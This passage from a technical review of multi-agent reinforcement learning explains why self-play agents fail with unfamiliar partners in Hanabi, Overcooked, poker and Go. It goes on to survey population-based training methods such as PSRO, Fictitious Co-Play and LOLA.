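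The replacement partners were trained with the same algorithm, network design and map, so on average they are as skilled as the original partners. The loss must therefore come from habits that fitted one particular partner. The last two rows, Gathering and Pathfind, serve as a check. In Gathering the agents collect apples and cannot tag each other, and in Pathfind both earn a point once both have reached their destinations. Swapping partners does almost no harm in either game, presumably because the agents have little need to coordinate. In laser tag the loss grows with the size of the map, as the agents see less of what is going on.

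Both agents kept learning and adjusting to each other throughout training, but their policies were still brittle. A partner that learns does not by itself supply variety, because the two agents settle into each other's habits and each ends up practising with a single, predictable partner. Lanctot and colleagues reduced the loss on the largest map to 15% by training against a mixture of policies instead of one.

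As in other cross-play tests, all the policies are frozen, so the 72% loss comes from playing with an unfamiliar partner, not from the partner continuing to learn.

### Hanabi: why separately trained partners misread each other

We can't tell from the laser-tag scores what the partners had come to rely on. This is easier to see in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. The players build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. A perfect game scores 25, and three wrong plays end the game. Each player can see the other's hand but not their own. A hint points out all the cards of one colour or one rank in the partner's hand. Hints are limited, so good pairs give them extra meanings.

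Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods, using four network designs and three seeds per design. Each pairing played 10,000 games.

| Training method | With its own partner | With agents from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play (SAD) | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

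SAD, the simplified action decoder, was then among the best self-play methods for the game. Its agents lose 89% of their score when their training partners are replaced, calculated with the same formula as for laser tag. One agent hinted at the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but the partner it scored worst with took that hint to mean "play your second card".

Nothing in the rules favours either reading. *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) notes that the five colours can be renamed in 5! = 120 ways without changing the game. A colour code therefore has many equally good versions that differ only in which colours they use, and each training run ends up with whichever version it finds first. Self-play rewards a pair for having a code, whether or not a stranger would choose the same one.

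Hu and colleagues reduce the problem to a game with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one, and they score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers pay 1 point and the tenth pays 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine and earns 1 with its own partner. Policies from two separate runs match only one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. Both would do better with the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one a stranger can single out. Self-play never picks it because it pays less in training.

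Their remedy, other-play, changes what training maximises:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\, J\big(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)\big).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the set of relabellings that leave the game unchanged, and $\phi(\pi^2)$ is the partner's policy after one of them, drawn at random. In the lever game, a policy that always pulls a particular 1-point lever now earns only 1/9 on average in training, because the relabelling moves its partner to a random one of the nine. No other lever is worth 0.9, so the relabelling leaves that lever in place. Pulling it still earns 0.9, and training selects it. In Hanabi, each agent receives its own random permutation of the colours at the start of every episode, so a code such as "blue means discard" fails during training and disappears.

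Other-play raised an agent's score with unfamiliar partners from 2.52 to 15.32 and barely lowered its score with its own partner, so the colour codes had contributed very little. However, other-play removes only the conventions that depend on which label is which. The rule "any colour hint means play your fifth card" stays the same under all 120 permutations of the colours, and the partner with which the best other-play agent scored lowest used exactly that rule. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) extends the method to equivalences other than relabellings.

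Other-play also has to be given the environment's symmetries, which are computationally hard to find in a new environment. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) point this out in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*. They instead use a series of agents, each learning to play with the agent one level below. Hu and colleagues had tried this idea before, but their agents scored at most 2.48 with partners they had not trained with. Cui and colleagues trained all the levels at the same time and report competitive results.

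The choice of training partner explains only part of the collapse. In the third row of the table, the network also learns to predict whether each of its cards is playable, and this alone helped more than other-play did. This extra task seems to push agents towards acting on what the hints literally reveal. The variety of network designs also matters. The scores of an earlier set of self-play agents that differed only in their seeds dropped from 23.99 to 20.99, a much smaller loss than SAD's.

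Hu and colleagues then tested one of those milder agents with people. They recruited 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts, and each played one game with the self-play agent and one with an other-play agent. The self-play agent averaged 9.15 points, and 85% of its games ended early after three wrong plays. The other-play agent averaged 15.75, with 45% ending early, and scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks. Both averages are higher than they would be under the usual rule, because players kept their points after a third wrong play instead of scoring 0.

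Twenty games per agent is a small sample, but the difference between the agents is large. The trial also shows how much a good cross-play score can overstate performance with people. The self-play agent scored 20.99 with agents it had not trained with but that used the same training method, and less than half that with people.

### Overcooked: human models and real people

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, used human behaviour in training. They built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a small kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns the team 20 points. The game has five kitchen layouts and lasts 400 steps.

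Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing about 16 games in each kitchen and split the recordings in half. They trained a network on each half to predict a person's next action, a technique known as behaviour cloning. They used one network as a training partner and the other, the proxy human, only for testing. They compared self-play agents with agents that had trained alongside the first network, using five seeds and 100 games per agent. They also included agents from population-based training, in which three agents train with one another and mutated copies of the best replace the worst.

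The self-play and population agents scored very well when paired with themselves and far worse with the proxy human. With the proxy human, they had difficulty matching even the cloned network, which is trained only to imitate people, not to score. The agents trained with the human model did much better. Some of any such drop comes from the partner's clumsiness, so Carroll and colleagues also trained an agent directly with the proxy human to measure how well a prepared partner could do. The self-play agents scored far below that agent too.

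In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agents had learned to use only the top one, and they stood waiting for soup from it while their human partner filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they acted as if all traffic would go one way round for a given task, and they kept colliding with people until the people moved aside.

The human model was a frozen partner that responded to the ego agent but never learned. It still prepared the agent better than the self-play partner, which learned throughout training. At least in this game, the training partner's resemblance to a person mattered more than whether it kept changing.

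Carroll and colleagues consider another explanation, that the human model was more erratic and so exposed the ego agent to more situations. They doubt it, partly because population-based training should have given the same benefit and didn't. But three agents with the same network design are a very small population, so this test is weak.

An agent that relies on a human model can also fail when its partner behaves differently from the model. In two of the kitchens, a planning program that searches ahead for a near-optimal course of action replaced reinforcement learning. The planner did well when it had the exact model of its partner. When it planned with one human model but played with another, the pair often got stuck in loops that lasted for the rest of the game. The two models were built from halves of the same data. Both were deterministic in these runs, which removed the random moves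 that might have broken a loop.

With real people the pattern was the same but weaker. Sixty people recruited online each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained on the human model did best in three kitchens, was about level with the best alternative in the other two, and did significantly better than self-play overall (p = .01). That result excludes 41 games in which the researchers judged that people were not cooperating and mostly tested the agent, for instance by getting in its way. With those games included, the advantage over self-play just misses significance (p = .06). Excluding them makes sense for a study of cooperation, but a robot in a public place will also encounter people who test it or get in its way.

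Carroll and colleagues suspect that the gap shrank because people adapt. In the smallest kitchen, a self-play agent carrying soup always took the same route to the counter, even when someone was in the way, and people learned to keep clear. Unlike a frozen network, people can learn during the test, and here their learning seems to have recovered some of the lost performance. They had good reason to help because the game was cooperative. The agent trained on the human model gained less from people's adaptation because it needed less help and its own training partner had never adapted. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they modelled people as stationary and name people who learn as a problem for future work.

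Proxy humans can also miss some of the ways people play. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compares the cloned models with the recorded players in three of the kitchens, measuring the share of deliveries and pot-filling that each player did. The models covered only part of the range of human play. An agent can therefore do well with a proxy and still be unprepared for some of the people the proxy is supposed to represent.

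### Whether the gap persists

In 2019 Carroll and colleagues suggested training one agent on arbitrary kitchens. An agent that has to cook anywhere might need more general habits, and self-play might then be enough. Researchers have since tried this. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) report in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* that self-play across many kitchens produces agents that work better with people, but their own experiments indicate that the agents still depend on the partner.

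Their simplest test is a foraging game in which two agents earn a reward only if both go to the same one of two goals and stay there. Self-play agents trained with many goal positions coped well with new positions, but their score dropped when they met a new partner. When both the positions and the partner were new, they scored about half as much as agents trained with a pool of frozen partners. In Overcooked, Zhang and colleagues found that training across many kitchens had not led separate self-play runs to a common way of working. When agents from these runs were placed just below a pot with an onion in hand, some tended to walk left and others to turn to the pot.

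Zhang and colleagues also had 73 people each play 200 steps with each of six agents. The agent trained in varied kitchens with a frozen pool of partners scored highest on average, ahead of the one trained by self-play across kitchens. Participants also rated the highest-scoring agent the most adaptable.

You, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, report a result in the same direction. They generated 6,000 kitchens and tested agents with a human proxy in five kitchens the agents had not seen. Two self-play baselines scored lower than an agent that also practised with frozen copies of its earlier selves. Their method also chooses training kitchens differently, so the change in partners may not account for the whole gain.

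Other-play still works in Yokai, a newer card game, though Wolski and colleagues found that cross-play scores there tend to fall into separate clusters instead of spreading evenly, as one would expect if some pairs of runs happen to share a convention and others don't. Plain self-play still has a gap between scores with the training partner and scores with a new one, but the gap is much smaller for methods designed to close it.

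### Poker: the best response to a fixed opponent

Replacing the training partner may be less harmful in competitive games than in cooperative ones. Carroll and colleagues explain why self-play programs beat human experts at Go without having trained against them. If a program has prepared for the strongest possible replies, a weaker reply can only help it. In their example, a competitive program whose plan should earn 3 points gets 7 when its opponent makes a mistake, whereas a cooperative program whose plan should earn 8 gets 1 when its partner makes a mistake.

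A program trained to beat one fixed opponent lacks that protection, which comes from preparing for the worst case. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) showed this for two-player Texas Hold'em in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*. They observed each of seven poker programs for up to about 5 million hands and built a statistical model of its play. They used each model to compute a best response in a simplified version of the game, then played each response against all seven programs and an eighth that approximates a Nash equilibrium. Most matchups consisted of ten matches of 500,000 hands each.

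The table gives winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand. For comparison, a player who folds every hand loses 750. The averages over the other seven programs were calculated from the published results.

| Program the response was built to beat | Best response: against that program | Best response: against the other seven | Restricted Nash response: against that program | Restricted Nash response: against the other seven |
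|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −167 | 85 | 37 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −472 | 582 | 7 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −318 | 293 | 11 |
| S1239 | 106 | −11 | 111 | 52 |

The response to A60 wins very large sums from A60 but loses to every other opponent at nearly two-thirds of the rate of a player who always folds. A60 is a weak program that the equilibrium program beats by 93, yet all six best responses built for other opponents lose to it. Even a tiny change in the opponent reduces a response's winnings. S1239 and S1399 come from the same method and differ only in how long it ran, but the response to S1399 wins 75 from S1239, while the response built for S1239 wins 106.

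The restricted Nash response in the last two columns is a hedge. Suppose the model $\sigma_{\text{fix}}$ describes the opponent correctly in a fraction $p$ of hands, and that in the rest the opponent plays whatever hurts most. In a two-player zero-sum game, with $u$ for the program's winnings, the response solves

$$\max_{\sigma}\Big[\,p\,u(\sigma, \sigma_{\text{fix}}) + (1-p)\min_{\sigma'} u(\sigma, \sigma')\Big].$$

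At $p = 1$ this is the ordinary best response, and at $p = 0$ it is an equilibrium strategy.

In rock-paper-scissors, if the model predicts that the opponent always plays rock, the best response is to always play paper. This wins 1 a round if the model is right and loses 1 a round if the opponent plays scissors instead. For any $p$ between 1/3 and 2/3, the restricted response plays paper two-thirds of the time and rock the rest. It wins an average of 2/3 a round against an opponent that always plays rock and loses at most 1/3 a round to any opponent, so the hedge gives up a third of the winnings to cut the worst-case loss by two-thirds.

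The trade-off is similarly favourable in poker. Johanson and colleagues set $p$ separately for each opponent so that the worst possible opponent could win only about 100 per hand. The response to A60 then wins about a quarter as much from A60 as before, but its average against the other seven opponents rises from −472 to 7. Johanson and colleagues also prove that no other strategy with the same worst-case limit would win more against the model.

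Unlike cross-play scores, this limit also covers opponents that learn, because nothing they discover about a fixed strategy can let them win more per hand on average than the worst-case opponent would. However, Johanson and colleagues computed the limit in their simplified game, and it may differ in full poker. Cooperative games have no useful equivalent, since the worst possible partner in Hanabi can end any game with three wrong plays.

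The hedged responses also worked better as options for an adaptive program. Johanson and colleagues gave one program four best responses and another four restricted Nash responses, and let each shift during a match towards whichever response was winning. Both programs then played two competition programs that had not been used to build the responses. Over matches of 1,000 hands, the program with restricted Nash responses won more than the equilibrium program did, and the one with best responses did poorly.

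## Training against a changing population: the algorithms and their results in games

The hedged poker strategies prepare a program for one modelled opponent and for the worst case. Developers can also train the learner with many opponents or partners instead of one. The methods differ mainly in how they produce these other agents and whether the agents keep changing while the learner trains.

### Self-play and fictitious play

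In plain self-play, the opponent changes with every update, but the learner plays only against the latest version of itself. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, it can cycle through the same strategies indefinitely without becoming harder to beat.

In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each player counts the opponent's moves so far and plays the best reply to their average. Suppose the opponent has played rock in 50 of 100 rounds, paper in 30 and scissors in 20. Against that record, paper gains 0.30 a round, while rock loses 0.10 and scissors loses 0.20, so the player chooses paper. Julia Robinson proved the same year that in two-player zero-sum games the averages converge to an equilibrium. The moves keep changing, so a developer who wants the guarantee has to deploy the whole average, for example by drawing a stored policy at random for each game. An exact equilibrium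 strategy limits what any opponent can win on average, even one that learns.

In other games the averages may never settle, as Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 with a game much like this one. Two players each pick one of three doors. The chaser scores 1 if both pick the same door, and the runner scores 1 if it picks the door after the chaser's (B after A, C after B, A after C). Otherwise, both score 0. Suppose both are at door A. Once A leads in the chaser's record, the runner's best reply is B, so it moves there. The chaser stays at A until B leads in the runner's record, then moves to B, and the pattern repeats at the next door. As the records grow, the lead takes longer to change. In the long run, each stretch between moves by either player lasts about 47% longer than the one before (the ratio solves $r^3 = r^2 + 1$). The averages therefore never converge to the only equilibrium, in which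 both players use each door a third of the time.

Lanctot and colleagues point out that fictitious play converges in games where all players share the same payoff. This convergence does little to help players coordinate with partners they did not train with. In the lever game, two players who both start with lever 3 will pull it forever, and another pair may do the same with lever 7.

### PSRO: a table of policies

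Policy-Space Response Oracles, or PSRO, comes from the same paper as the laser-tag tests. It treats whole policies as if they were single moves in a larger game. Each player has a list of policies, and the algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Play the listed policies against each other and enter the average scores in a payoff table.
2. Solve the table for a mixture over each player's list, for example an equilibrium.
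3. Train a new policy for each player by reinforcement learning, against opponents drawn from the other side's mixture.
4. Add the new policies to the lists.

During step 3 the opponents are frozen, so each new policy faces a stationary process.

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose both lists start with "always rock". The best response is paper, which is added to both lists. In the table for rock and paper, both players choose paper at equilibrium, so the next best response is scissors. With all three on the lists, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. Nothing beats that mixture, so the algorithm stops.

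Different mixtures in step 2 give several older methods. If all the weight goes on the newest policy, each new policy is trained against only the previous one. Equal weights give fictitious play, and equilibrium weights give double oracle. Lanctot and colleagues also give every policy a minimum weight, so that the learner keeps meeting opponents that no equilibrium would include.

Double oracle always reaches an equilibrium in a finite two-player game, though it may have to include every strategy first, as it does in rock-paper-scissors. The guarantee is weaker with neural networks. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) describes convergence in two-player zero-sum games as the population grows, as long as new policies keep being added. But *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022) notes that reinforcement learning needs a lot of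 data to find each response and may not find a good one. *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) states that the guarantees do not hold beyond two-player zero-sum games.

The doorway game shows one reason. Once Go and Wait are both on the lists, the table has three equilibria: the first robot always goes while the second waits, the second always goes while the first waits, or each goes with probability 3/14. The solver has to pick one, and later policies train only for that one. *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* (2021) studies a variant that uses correlated equilibria, in which the players' choices can depend on a shared signal. The right-of-way rule is an example, with the direction of approach as the signal, but it still fails with a stranger who has never learned it.

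Filling the table requires many simulated games. With 10 policies per player, two players need 100 entries and five players need 100,000. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) identifies these games as the part of the method that uses the most computing. Lanctot and colleagues tested a parallel version that needs fewer computing resources and stores no table. It trains a fixed number of levels at the same time, and each level plays against a mixture of opponents from the levels up to its own, so its opponents change while it learns.

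This version cut the loss from unfamiliar partners on the largest laser-tag map to 25% with three levels, 16% with five and 15% with ten. With ten levels, the score with the original partner fell by only 7%.

Lanctot and colleagues also tested these methods on Leduc poker, a small game with a six-card deck. PSRO and its parallel version approached equilibrium quickly but then stalled, and a neural version of fictitious play eventually became harder to exploit than either. However, the two PSRO methods won more against fixed, weaker opponents. They seem to trade some safety for the ability to recognise and exploit opponents' mistakes.

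### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind's StarCraft II program, AlphaStar, trained in a larger population called a league, which Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019). The league had main agents, which would become the finished players, and exploiters, which searched for weaknesses in either the current main agents or the whole league. The system periodically added frozen copies of its agents to the league. It also periodically reset exploiters to a network that imitated human players, so that they would look for new weaknesses.

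A main agent played 35% of its games against itself and 50% against past members of the league. The remaining 15% were against old exploiters and earlier main agents that it could no longer beat. Among past members, it played the difficult ones most often. One rule for this gives each opponent the weight $(1-w)^2$, where $w$ is the main agent's chance of winning, so an opponent it beats half the time gets 25 times the weight of one it beats 90% of the time.

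The finished agents ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players. They no longer learned during their games against people, and they played anonymously, so people had little chance to study them. The league had trained the main agents against opponents that learned to beat them, but the games against people did not test how well the agents would perform against such opponents.

An exploiter is useful in a competitive game because a real opponent may also exploit the policy's weaknesses. In a cooperative game, an exploiter would sabotage the team, like the Hanabi partner that ends every game early, so cooperative methods need another source of difficult partners.

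### Fictitious Co-Play

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, proposed a simple method for Overcooked. They trained 32 self-play agents that differed only in their random seeds. From each run they kept three checkpoints (saved copies of the network), taken at the start, when the agent earned half its final reward, and at the end. They froze all 96 copies and trained one new agent to play well with all of them.

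The partners vary in their conventions because they come from different seeds, and in skill because they come from different checkpoints. They never adjust to the new agent, so it has to adapt to them. Its network has a memory, so it can respond to what the partner has done so far in the game without changing its weights.

If each self-play run in the lever game settles at random on one of the nine equal levers, the chance that no run settles on a given lever is 62% with four runs and 2% with 32. Strouse and colleagues concede that a more complex game might need an unrealistically large population.

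They first tested the agent with three kinds of unfamiliar partner: a network that imitated people, other self-play agents, and untrained networks. The table shows average soup deliveries per game across five kitchens.

| Test partner | Full method | Final checkpoints only | Final checkpoints, varied network designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Unfamiliar self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
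| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

The agent made fewer than half as many deliveries with the human proxy when it trained only with experts. Varying the network designs recovered part of the loss but did not help when the early checkpoints were included.

In the trial with people, 114 participants each played 20 one-minute games, with partners and kitchens in random order. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered the most soup on average (p < 0.001 against every alternative). Participants also preferred that agent to the self-play agent, to an agent from a population that trained together, and to one trained with a human model as in the study by Carroll and colleagues. The Fictitious Co-Play agent moved around its partner more readily and, like the participants, used both pots about equally.

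An agent trained without human data surprisingly beat one trained with a human model, but that model had little data to learn from, because Strouse and colleagues recorded only five human games per kitchen and used half of that data for the test proxy. People also had little time to learn a partner's habits in the one-minute games, so the result is evidence about unfamiliar partners more than about partners that adapt.

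The pool can also miss a whole way of playing. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* describes a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes. Onion soup is the efficient choice, so every self-play agent makes it, whatever its seed. When a person wants to make tomato soup, the Fictitious Co-Play agent spoils the plan. More seeds would not help, because self-play would still train every partner to make onion soup.

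### Making the partners more different

Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, reward the training partners for variety. If $\bar\pi(a \mid s)$ is the average probability that the partners in the population give to action $a$ in state $s$, a partner that takes this action receives

$$R(s,a) - \alpha \log \bar\pi(a \mid s),$$

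where $R$ is the ordinary reward and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the bonus. The bonus is large for actions that the population rarely takes. On average it equals the entropy of $\bar\pi$, a measure of how evenly the population spreads its choices.

This measure cannot distinguish partners who follow different conventions from partners who act at random. If half the partners always pass on the left and half always pass on the right, the average policy is 50:50 and its entropy is 0.69. A population in which every partner flips a coin has the same entropy, but it has no convention to learn.

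Zhao and colleagues then freeze the partners and train the final agent with them. They rank the partners by how badly the agent currently scores with them and sample in proportion to rank, which adapts the league's idea of favouring difficult opponents. With five partners and the simplest setting, the hardest gets 33% of the games and the easiest 7%. Each partner's share can change as the agent improves, although the partners stay the same.

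When paired with a human proxy, this agent outscored Fictitious Co-Play in all five kitchens, with a training population of 5 compared with 10 for Fictitious Co-Play. Removing either the entropy bonus or the priority for hard partners made it worse. It also had the highest average score in a trial with people recruited online, about the same as two people playing together. However, Zhao and colleagues took the results for plain self-play with human partners from the earlier study by Carroll and colleagues, and their Fictitious Co-Play population was much smaller than the original 32.

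They also prove a lower bound on the agent's score when it plays with a person, but the bound holds only if some member of the population plays almost as that person does. A developer cannot determine from the proof whether the population contains such a member.

CoMeDi, the method in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), searches directly for incompatible conventions. It adds partners one at a time and rewards each new one for scoring well with a copy of itself and badly with the existing partner it does best with. A new partner could earn this reward by detecting when its partner is not a copy of itself and then playing badly. To prevent this, some training games start with the new partner and that existing partner, then switch to two copies of the new one, which must score well from that point. Of the agents tested with people, only CoMeDi's scored significantly above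 the average that people reached with an expert human partner (p = 0.045).

### PopGen: partners written as code

Researchers can also use words to describe the partners they want. In *POPGEN*, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose distinct styles of play, such as that of a cook who only takes onions to the pot, and turn each description into a short program. The model then used recordings of the program at work to judge whether it matched the description. If it didn't, a second model gave feedback and the first tried again, until a program matched or the attempts ran out. The final agent trained with four of these frozen programs, and more often with the difficult ones.

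Teiletche and colleagues compared this agent with four others in four games. In rendezvous, two agents must meet at one of four landmarks. In foraging, they must collect food together, and in predator-prey, they can hunt rabbits alone or stags together. The fourth game is Overcooked. Each game had four scripted test partners that no agent had trained with. The table gives the average reward over five runs and, in brackets, the average reward with each run's worst partner.

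| Source of training partners | Rendezvous | Foraging | Predator-prey | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopGen | 1.70 (1.41) | 0.87 (0.76) | 1.59 (1.33) | 121 (31) |
| CoMeDi | 1.56 (1.40) | 0.59 (0.49) | 1.02 (0.64) | 86 (11) |
| Maximum entropy | 1.45 (0.62) | 0.72 (0.68) | 1.30 (0.98) | 34 (2) |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 0.93 (0.00) | 0.80 (0.73) | 1.27 (1.07) | 41 (0) |
| Separate self-play runs | 1.01 (0.00) | 0.81 (0.71) | 1.21 (1.04) | 63 (0) |

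PopGen has the highest average in every environment, but its lead over CoMeDi in rendezvous and Overcooked is within the variation between runs. CoMeDi did much better with the two Overcooked partners that only serve soup, earning rewards of 141 and 112, while PopGen earned 53 with each.

The Overcooked comparison also puts Fictitious Co-Play at a disadvantage. Its pool came from four self-play runs instead of 32, and the self-play agents had barely learned the game. Teiletche and colleagues examined 20 such agents and found that serving soup made up about 0% of the steps each one completed. An agent that trains with partners like these has little chance to learn a full division of labour.

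They attribute the weak baselines to self-play runs that converge on the same few strategies. That explanation fits Overcooked, where nearly all the runs concentrated on onions. In rendezvous, however, four self-play agents covered 2.8 of the four landmarks on average, about the same as the 2.7 expected from four agents choosing landmarks at random. The incomplete coverage there looks like the ordinary result of having only four runs.

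Performance also depended on the number of distinct training partners. With the training budget held constant, Overcooked agents that trained with one or two PopGen behaviours scored about zero with their worst test partner in every run. With three or more behaviours, the worst-case reward rose sharply, to as much as 39, and the average reward levelled off after four. All the test partners were fixed programs rather than people.

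### Population size and partners that keep training

Larger populations do not always help. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games*, Hui, Yu and colleagues (2025) reduced the resources a population needs by letting its members share most of one network, with a small separate module for each. They used this design for their own method, ScaPT, and for two others, maximum entropy and TrajeDi, the second of which rewards partners for producing different sequences of play. They tested the main agents in five-player Hanabi with agents from four self-play methods.

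| Population size | TrajeDi | Maximum entropy | ScaPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.71 | 7.08 | 6.18 |
| 5 | 8.38 | 8.84 | 11.35 |
| 8 | 9.86 | 10.48 | 11.39 |
| 15 | 9.01 | 8.25 | 9.10 |

All three methods did worse with 15 partners than with 8. Each method had only four runs and the scores varied a good deal, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Every run had the same number of training epochs, so using 15 partners meant less practice with each one, which may explain part of the drop.

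In two-player Hanabi, Hui and colleagues also found a method whose cross-play score was very misleading. Agents trained by off-belief learning scored 23.80 with agents from other runs of the same method, but 3.80 with 40 outside agents. ScaPT scored 20.77 and 15.95 in the same two tests. Wolski and colleagues compared only variants of a single method, so their result does not rule out a mismatch like this when different methods are compared.

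Hui and colleagues use the term "evolving games" for games with a shifting pool of partners, and in their work the partners learn alongside the main agent. They compared six training modes, which differ in whether the main agent also plays with copies of itself (self-play) and whether the partners earn rewards for playing with the main agent, with copies of themselves, or both. The best mode combined self-play for the main agent with partners rewarded for playing with it. Removing the main agent's self-play from this mode gave the worst results, while also rewarding the partners for their own self-play brought no further benefit.

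None of the six modes used frozen partners, so the comparison cannot show whether the partners' learning helped. The 40 test agents were frozen, as in other cross-play tests.

*Heterogeneous Multi-agent Zero-Shot Coordination by Coevolution* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2022) trains two populations together, one of agents and one of partners. The method is intended for tasks where the two sides have different abilities, such as a robot arm that lifts heavy parts for a human worker. In each generation it pairs agents with random partners, to keep any pair from settling into a convention of its own, and updates both. It stores partners that behave differently from those it already has, and picks the next generation's partners from this archive. The method outperformed self-play, and Xue and colleagues report that it also outperformed earlier population methods.

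| Method | What the learner trains with | What changes while it trains |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | Copies of itself | The copies, at every update |
| Fictitious play | The average of past play | The average, as new play is added |
| PSRO | A mixture of earlier policies | Nothing until the next round |
| AlphaStar's league | Itself, exploiters and frozen past agents | The live agents and the matchmaking |
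| Fictitious Co-Play | Frozen checkpoints | Nothing |
| Maximum entropy | Frozen partners | How often it meets each one |
| PopGen | Frozen programs | How often it meets each one |
| ScaPT and coevolution | Partners that also train | The partners |

Fictitious Co-Play and maximum entropy, the methods with the best evidence from trials with people, both freeze the partners before the final agent starts training. The variety of partners prepares the agent for someone with unfamiliar habits, but it does not teach the agent how its behavior in one encounter affects what others do in later ones. For example, a frozen population may include people who walk straight at robots, but none who started doing so because the robot kept stepping aside.

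Partners that learn during training do not automatically fill this gap. An agent whose memory is cleared after every game observes their learning only as a slow change in its partners, and it cannot connect that change with its own actions in earlier games.

### Go: strong self-play programs and trained adversaries

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) froze KataGo, a leading open-source Go program trained mainly by self-play, and trained an adversary against it. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though Go should be a favourable case for self-play. Go is a two-player zero-sum game with no hidden information, and the best programs play far above human level.

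The adversary wins by exploiting a weakness in KataGo rather than by playing Go well. In its most effective attack, it lets KataGo form a large ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, then gradually encircles the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late, and it loses the whole ring. The attack also worked against other strong Go programs that the adversary had never played, and human experts learned to carry it out without a computer's help.

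Carroll and colleagues had argued that a competitive program prepared for the strongest replies can only gain from weaker ones. KataGo's losses show how much this argument depends on complete preparation. Self-play had evidently not taught KataGo to handle these rings, so its play in those positions was far from an equilibrium strategy. An opponent that could keep playing and learning against the fixed program found this weakness.

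Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developers had already adopted, adds hand-made examples of the attack to the training positions. The second alternates between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, much as PSRO adds a new response in each round. The third replaces KataGo's convolutional network, which builds a representation of the board from small patches, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

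Some of the defended programs resisted known attacks, but none withstood an adversary newly trained against it. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the same encirclement. Even after several rounds of training against adversaries, KataGo could handle only particular versions of the attack, not encircled groups in general.

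## Experiments in which the other agent keeps learning

In the Go experiments the adversary learned while KataGo stayed fixed, and both agents stay fixed in cross-play tests. A more direct test lets the co-agent change while the ego agent is interacting with it. In some studies the co-agent learns from what the ego agent does, in others it improves on a preset schedule, and in others it only switches from one fixed strategy to another.

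### LOLA: a gradient through the opponent's next step

In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (LOLA), Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players lose 1 if they both cooperate and 2 if they both defect. If only one defects, it loses nothing and the other loses 3. A policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round.

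Let $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$ be the two agents' policy parameters, and $V^1$ and $V^2$ their expected returns. An ordinary learner, which Foerster and colleagues call naive, follows the gradient of its own return and treats the opponent as fixed:

$$\Delta\theta^1 = \delta\,\nabla_{\theta^1} V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2),$$

where $\delta$ is the step size. A LOLA agent maximises the return it will get after the opponent has taken a naive step of its own, $\Delta\theta^2 = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta^2} V^2$. That step depends on $\theta^1$, so the update gains a term:

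$$\Delta\theta^1 = \delta\,\nabla_{\theta^1} V^1 + \delta\eta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta^2} V^1\big)^{\top}\,\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2} V^2.$$

In the extra term, $\nabla_{\theta^2} V^1$ measures what agent 1 gains when the opponent's policy changes, and the mixed derivative measures how agent 1 can redirect that change. Like policy regret, the update treats the opponent's reaction as something the agent causes.

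A simplified case shows why this leads to reciprocity. Suppose the opponent cooperates with probability $q$ in every round. Agent 1 cooperates with probability $c$ after the opponent has cooperated and $d$ after it has defected. Cooperating always costs a player 1 and gives the other 2, so the long-run payoffs per round are

$$V^1 = -2 - \big[qc + (1-q)d\big] + 2q, \qquad V^2 = -2 - q + 2\big[qc + (1-q)d\big].$$

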